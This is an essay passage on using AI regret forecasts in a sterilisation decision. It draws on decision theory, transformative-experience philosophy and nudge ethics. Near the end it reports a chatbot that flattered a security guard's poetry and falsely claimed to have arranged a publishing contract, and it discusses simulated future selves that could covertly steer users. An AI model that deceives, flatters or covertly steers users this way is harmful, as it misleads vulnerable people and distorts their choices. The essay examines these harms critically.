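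Calibration does not settle which group to compare Ana with, since a score of 20.3% would have been well calibrated for one group she resembles and a score of 6.3% for another. More personal data would not necessarily solve this, because each added detail leaves fewer women like her to learn from. If she is a childless 28-year-old nurse who has two sisters and once thought about adopting, the data may include nobody who matches her.

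Checking calibration takes many people and a long time. To confirm with 95% confidence that a score of 20% is right to within five percentage points, a hospital would need to follow about 250 women who had received that score. A forecast of how they will feel in twelve years takes twelve years to check. By then contraception, fertility treatment and attitudes to childlessness may have changed, so the result may not apply to the next group. The best long-term evidence already has this problem, because it comes from women who had the operation around forty years ago.

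Ana's outcome can't show whether her forecast was good either, because a 20% chance of regret is consistent with her regretting the operation at 40 or not. A forecaster can only show that a probability is accurate across many people, and Ana makes this decision only once.

### What the evidence supports telling Ana

Her gynaecologist can say with some confidence that most women do not come to regret sterilisation, and that regret is more common among those sterilised young. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, found the same relationship with age. But the gynaecologist has much less reason to give her a single figure, because the estimate could be 6%, 13% or 20% depending on the study, the question and the group, and the evidence about childless women is mixed.

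Algorithms have matched or beaten people's partners at predicting one treatment preference, and language models can reproduce some of people's survey answers. Both results concern answers that people had already given or would soon give. Nobody has shown that a personalised model can use what a competent woman says before an irreversible choice to predict how she will judge it ten years later more accurately than her age and stated wishes do.

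Researchers could test this without waiting ten years. Long-running panels like the Dutch one may already include answers that some women gave before sterilisation. Researchers could ask those women now whether they want a reversal, whether they think they chose wrongly, and whether their doctors should have refused. They could then test whether a model given only data recorded before the operation can predict the later answers. They would probably need several panels to find enough women like Ana.

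## When the choice or the forecast changes what is later wanted

What Ana will think at 40 may depend on what happens to her at 28, so there may be no single opinion for a model to predict. If she has the operation, she will spend the next twelve years building a life without children, and if the hospital refuses her, she may spend some of those years raising a child. Hearing the forecast may also change what she comes to want.

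### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argues in *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, that ordinary decision theory works for medium-sized decisions but not for the biggest ones. A big decision is likely to transform a person's beliefs and values and cannot be reversed, and the person knows this when they decide. Afterwards, the option they rejected stays on their mind, and they may judge the life they chose by comparing it with the one they gave up. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved.

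Such decisions are hard to make rationally. People normally choose whatever best satisfies their desires, given what they believe, but a big decision changes those desires, and the person will judge her life by a standard she could not foresee when she chose. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) mentions a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child and became boring in the way he had feared, but he was happy. It is hard to say whether he chose rightly, because he would have answered differently before and after having the child.

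L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014) adds a problem about knowledge. In its example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they would never go back, but they also say that no human can understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is poor evidence for you, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Paul thinks many important decisions have this structure, including whether to have a first child. Philosophers call such choices transformative. *Transformative Experience* (Crockett, 2026) defines transformative experiences as those that give people knowledge they could not otherwise gain and profoundly change their preferences, values and goals.

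Paul argues that statistics and advice from friends leave out what the experience would be like for you, but does not dismiss them. Paul proposes choosing based on whether you want to discover who you would become.

In Ana's case, the transformative path is mainly the one she is trying to avoid, having a child. She already knows what it is like to live without children, and her daily life would probably change little after the operation, but she cannot imagine being a parent from the inside. Parents may tell her that she would love it, and a model trained on parents' answers may predict the same, but those parents, like the vampires, have already been changed by the experience. Ana can reasonably reply that she does not want to find out who she would become.

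Ana has less experience of living with a permanent choice. Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible ones where possible, such as living with someone before marrying or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a permanent job there. An intrauterine device would let Ana do something similar. After five years with one, she would know how she felt at 33 about not having children, but not how it felt to be unable to have them.

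### A forecast for each path

Suppose Ana's gynaecologist asks the model about both paths and gets these answers:

| | Glad of what happened | Wishes it had gone the other way |
|---|---|---|
| If Ana has the operation | 80% | 20% |
| If she does not | 75% | 25% |

Both forecasts are conditional on the path Ana takes, so neither gives the chance that she will want children at 40 regardless of which one it is. She will probably approve of whichever path she takes.

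If the hospital asks only about the operation, the model will predict that Ana would probably approve of it later. But if Ana's mother asked the hospital to turn Ana away, the forecast would support that too, since there is a 75% chance that Ana would be glad afterwards. If later approval only has to be more likely than not, a hospital that considers a single path can justify almost anything people can get used to. With a 10% cut-off for regret, the hospital would have to reject both paths.

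The 75% is also harder to estimate than the 80%. Most 40-year-old women who have not been sterilised never asked to be, so their contentment is weak evidence of how Ana would feel if a hospital refused her. Researchers would need to follow women who asked for the operation and did not get it. The 80% does not have this problem, because most of the sterilised women in the data chose the operation, as Ana has.

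### Why being glad later can be a bad reason

People often decide what to do by asking what they will be glad they did. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. Harman realised she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and this seemed a good reason to work.

The same reasoning can lead to much worse conclusions. Harman imagines a 14-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. She predicts that if she has one, she will love the child and not wish she had waited. Her prediction is correct, but it seems a bad reason to conceive at 14. In another example, the parents of a deaf baby consider refusing a cochlear implant because they will love the deaf adult he becomes and not wish he had turned out differently.

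One could object that people are sometimes glad for bad reasons, for example because a drug has warped their judgement. Harman sets such cases aside. A mother who is glad that her child exists has made no mistake.

There must still be something wrong with the girl's reasoning, because she would also be glad if she waited. She could use the same argument to conclude both that she should have a baby now and that she should not. Ana could reach contradictory conclusions from her two forecasts in the same way.

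Harman considers a principle called Reflection for Desires, which might underlie such arguments. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be in no worse a position to judge then, you should have that preference now. This treats your later self rather like an expert. But Harman points out that it applies only once you have settled on a choice, because until then you cannot predict which preference you will have. So even if the principle is true, Ana cannot use it to decide. Her conditional forecasts describe two possible later selves who disagree, and she will become one of them only after choosing.

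The cinema and the baby plausibly differ because the gladness has different sources. Tomorrow's satisfaction with the paper is evidence that the work already matters more than the film tonight. The girl's gladness would come from loving a particular child, who will exist only if she conceives now. That love would give her a reason to be glad she had the child, but it doesn't give her a reason to conceive.

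Ana should therefore ask why her later self would be glad. Sterilised women may be glad because they no longer worry about pregnancy, which is a benefit Ana can weigh at 28. But a woman whom the hospital turned away may be glad because she adores her daughter, and that does not show that the hospital was right to refuse.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

The same difficulty has troubled economists and lawyers who want to help people make better decisions without forcing them. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommended "nudges", which steer people towards an option while leaving the others open. A cafeteria might list healthy food first, or a consent form might print Ana's 20% in large type. To limit what planners could do, they proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) explains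 that a nudge meets this test if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the relevant information, enough time and no errors of reasoning.

The test works well when someone already has a goal. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. Luke is glad when his doctor sends him reminders.

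It works less well for Mary, whose preference depends on the nudge. She likes whichever health insurance plan she is automatically enrolled in, whether it is a cheap one or an expensive one with better cover. She would approve of either nudge, so a planner cannot use her approval to choose between them. Similarly, Thomas is unsure about an operation and will follow his doctor's advice whether it is for or against.

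The economist Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection. According to Sunstein, Sugden accepts that the test can work for people who know they lack self-control, but doubts that many people would describe themselves that way. For everyone else, he argues, the test assumes that people have stable "latent preferences" underneath their mistakes, and psychology gives little support for this. If Thomas has no such preference, whoever designs the nudge is deciding what is good for him.

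Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never claimed to avoid paternalism, and that the test still rules out nudges people would dislike. He also asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, and 70% said they did. But he concedes that the test gives no answer for Mary or Thomas. In such cases, he suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. He also admits he is somewhat uncomfortable counting approval that a planner has manufactured, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

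Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, apply this test to transformative experiences and argue that it gives no unique answer when people might be happy with their choice either way. Measures of welfare may provide one, but it is a serious question whether anyone can compare such different lives on a single scale.

### Asking both before and after

An obvious fix is to ask people both before and after. This would stop a government from nudging a man to adopt a child he does not want, even if he would later be glad he did. It is close to dual approval, since the earlier and later selves must both agree.

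Pettigrew shows that a person's approval of a choice both before and after making it can still be misleading. Suppose a man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he does not adopt a child, he will keep these values. If he does, he will come to value everything less, with parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, yet by adopting he exchanges a life he would value at 120 for one he will value at 12. Each preference compares parenthood with childlessness by the standards he holds at the time, so neither shows how much worse his life will seem to him.

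Pettigrew therefore proposes taking a weighted average of how a person's different selves value each life, and checking whether it favours the nudge both before and after the nudge happens. If the man gives his present self three-quarters of the weight, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and remaining childless scores 120, so the test correctly rejects the nudge.

The new test is less convincing in the case that prompted it. Someone now values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Pettigrew first says that it seems wrong for a government to nudge this person into adopting. But with the same weights, adopting scores 38 and remaining childless scores 12, so the new test permits the nudge. It would permit it whenever the later self received more than one-thirtieth of the weight. Pettigrew accepts this result, but it may not reassure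 anyone who shared the original worry.

The planner also has to know the weights. Pettigrew thinks the planner can infer them from what people say and how they have chosen before, but notes that many people have never decided how much their later selves should count.

### Which later preferences to count

For Ana, the most useful repair is Bykvist's suggestion to compare the two paths by how good each life would seem to her while she was living it. The earlier calculation assumed that the operation would not affect what she came to want. If we drop that assumption but keep the same values, a sterilised later self still values her life at 6.4 on average. A later self who was not sterilised has a 75% chance of valuing her life at 9 and a 25% chance of valuing it at 4, for an average of 7.75. So Ana would value her life more on average without the operation, even though the operation leads to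 more approval.

Ana's present values still matter. She values the operation at 10 and going without it at 2, so the operation scores lower overall only if her later self gets more than about 0.86 of the weight. Under the earlier assumption, with the same 20% chance of regret, no weight on her later self made the operation score lower. The comparison changes the advice slightly here, but could change it much more with other figures.

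Another possible repair is to discount preferences that people have formed by adapting to their situation. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses these adaptive preferences and is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If Ana is sterilised, she might respond to being unable to have children by persuading herself that she never wanted them. Research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Ana's preference is strong, so this effect may be small for her.

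We cannot discount a preference merely because it is adaptive. If we discounted everything that circumstances had shaped, we would have no preferences left to consult. If we ignore the sterilised woman because she has adapted to childlessness, we should presumably also ignore the mother who has adapted to having a child. Kanwal and Tran mention feminist scholars who argue that inequality shapes what women want from work and family. Low pay and expensive childcare may have influenced Ana's wish at 28 not to have children, just as other people's disapproval of childless women may make her want a child at 40.

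A narrower rule is easier to defend: nobody should justify an intervention solely by the approval it would produce. This rule would bar the hospital from refusing Ana just because she would probably come to love the child she had as a result. It would also bar a surgeon from operating on her against her will just because she would probably get used to it. A surgeon who operates at Ana's request does not rely on her later approval, because she has already consented. The rule still allows parents to send a reluctant child to school, since they can point to the benefits of being able to read.

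Some of Ana's later preferences would be the same on both paths. At 40, she will presumably want to be healthy and free of pain, and to have had honest advice, whether or not she was sterilised. These preferences are good reasons to choose a skilled surgeon and treat any complications promptly. They may also bear on which method of sterilisation she chooses, since some are easier to reverse. But consulting only these shared preferences does not settle whether she should have the operation, because her two later selves are most likely to disagree about that. The unambiguous desirability test faces a similar problem.

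### Talking to an older self

An experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues is evidence that a forecast can influence a decision as well as inform it. Young adults talked for at least seven minutes with simulated versions of themselves 30 years older. A language model wrote memories for each older self, based on the participant's answers about their life and hopes.

The evidence that meeting a single older self makes people more likely to switch to the option that self chose is suggestive but weak. Among those who met only the self who had taken the second option, 15.4% switched to it, compared with 5.3% of the control group. The result for the first option was similar. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper's abstract calls the effect significant. The shift among people who met an older self for each option was larger and statistically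 significant.

The older selves had an effect even though, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As AI Advances, Tools to Connect to Your Future Self*, the researchers deliberately kept them from making suggestions.

The participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they followed through. Those who changed their minds tended to have weaker intentions afterwards, so some may have changed back. The conversations also didn't reduce people's conflict about their decisions any more than ordinary reflection did.

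Poonsiriwong and colleagues stress that the older selves are "simulations, not prophecies," that language models can invent details, and that people should treat the simulations as prompts for reflection. That is the right way to present such a system, but the experiment did not test whether the warning makes people less likely to follow what they hear. Ana might know that the woman on the screen is invented and still be shaken to hear her own voice, thirty years older, talking about grandchildren.

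### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast of regret can affect whether someone regrets a decision. Suppose Ana has the operation after hearing that she may well want it undone. If she then feels sad at a friend's baby shower, she may take the sadness as the start of the predicted regret, when she would otherwise have forgotten it by the next day. She might also tell a new partner that she is likely to change her mind. If he wants children, he might then stay with her and spend years hoping that she will seek a reversal.

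The forecast could also help prevent the regret. Ana might respond by telling partners early on that she cannot have children, or by finding friends who do not have any. If she is content at 40, the forecast may have been useful even though the regret it warned about did not happen.

These effects make accuracy a less reliable guide. Suppose doctors tell one group of women that they have a 10% chance of regretting the operation, and 10% do. They tell a similar group that the chance is 20%, and 20% do. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the first, although the second causes twice as much regret.

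A hospital could look for such effects by randomly varying how it words the forecast and comparing the women's answers years later. The comparison would have to include the women who decided against the operation, because one wording might simply deter those most likely to regret it.

A veto can also make a forecast seem right. Suppose the hospital turns Ana away because it predicts that she will want children. She becomes pregnant at 31, keeps the baby and at 40 is delighted to be a mother. The hospital may count this as a success, but it had predicted how she would feel after being sterilised, which nobody will ever find out. Her delight is partly a result of the refusal. If the hospital added her to the model's training data as a woman who had changed her mind, the model would become more likely to recommend refusing similar women.

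### Who builds the model

If a forecast can change what Ana wants, whoever designs it has some power over her later preferences as well as her present decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers service that partners with certain employers and shows users especially vivid future selves working for them. Because the message would come from the users' own faces and voices, the influence would be difficult to notice and resist. Ana could face something similar if her model came from a company that sells egg freezing, or from an insurer that would rather pay for one operation than for decades of contraception.

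A developer can influence Ana without falsifying anything. The developer chooses which women the model compares her with and what counts as regret, and her score depends on both. The wording of the forecast can influence her too. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survived than when they heard how many died. Ana's doctor could tell her that one woman in five will wish the operation undone, or that four in five will not, but it would be fairer to say both.

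Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing people several possible futures by default, making clear that these are not predictions, and letting people correct an older self that seems wrong. They also want such systems to support people's own thinking rather than act as advisers. These are sensible rules for a tool Ana uses to help her think.

They would not work for a model with a veto. If Ana could correct the model's prediction of her older self until it agreed with her, the veto would be worthless. If she could not, she would have to live with somebody else's decision about what she would be like at 40. A hospital that used such a model should at least publish who paid for it, which women's data it was trained on and what it predicts, and should let somebody with no stake in the operation check it.

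### The illusion of opting

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that even honest and accurate systems can undermine big decisions. Ji begins with an extreme case involving a dishonest and inaccurate system. A security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry in his spare time talked to a chatbot for months. It praised his poems, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and told him where to meet an agent. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but it never took place. Ji thinks the false statements were only part of the harm, because the chatbot had also changed which futures the guard thought were open to him.

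Ji's argument relies on Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting. People opt when they know that a decision is big and that they have a real choice. They convert when they feel that they have no alternative. They drift when they take a series of small steps without noticing where these lead. Ji fears that AI guidance will leave people with a menu of options and a feeling of having chosen, while actually leading them to convert or drift.

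This could happen to Ana without anyone deceiving her. Her doctor shows her the 20% and suggests using a removable device for a year. A year later, the model gives 19% and the doctor suggests another year. Each step is reasonable and she agrees to it, but at 36 she may find that she has never made the decision she came to make. Ullmann-Margalit recommends reversible steps like these to people facing a big decision. They help if Ana uses them to find out what she wants, but she is drifting if she loses sight of the larger decision.

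Ji also objects to treating a 20% chance of regret like a 20% chance of infection. Ana knows what an infection is and that she does not want one, but she does not yet know the values by which she might come to regret the operation. Better calibration would not solve this problem, because even from an exactly correct figure she could not learn what a life with that regret would be like or how much its disappointments should matter to her now.

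The natural reply is that nobody makes such decisions free from influence. Ana's parents, friends and former partners have shaped her idea of a good life, and the doctors who told Holly Brockwell she would regret being sterilised were making forecasts too. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and health campaigns deliberately try to change what people want. Even if Ana never sees the model, she will hear predictions about her future, many of them from people with strong opinions but no data. A published model would at least be easier to check than a doctor's hunch.

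Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but thinks AI is different because it can compress many slow and conflicting influences into one quick, coherent path. Ji supports this with examples and philosophical argument, not measurements, and the experiment with older selves is partly evidence against it. People who met several older selves became more willing to reconsider, and some chose an option that had not occurred to them before. A system designed to show several futures may therefore widen the range of options a person considers.

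The worry about many people relying on one system is stronger. Ana's aunt and her best friend may give her opposite advice, and neither advises all the other women in the country. If most hospitals bought the same model, its mistakes would push thousands of women in the same direction, and few would hear a different forecast. Ji adds that such guidance will have the most influence on people who have nobody else to ask. The reply that everyone is open to influence does not answer this concern, but using several independent models and human counsellors might reduce the problem.

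Ji proposes that developers and institutions should be honest about what prediction cannot settle, fit their guidance to people's actual circumstances and help repair the harm when that guidance turns out to be wrong. The last duty is the most demanding in Ana's case. A hospital could record why it delayed her and let her reapply quickly, or pay for a reversal if its model had encouraged an operation she came to regret. Making amends would be much harder if she became pregnant while she waited. She might later love the child and be unable to say she wished things had gone differently, even though the hospital had wronged her by making her wait.
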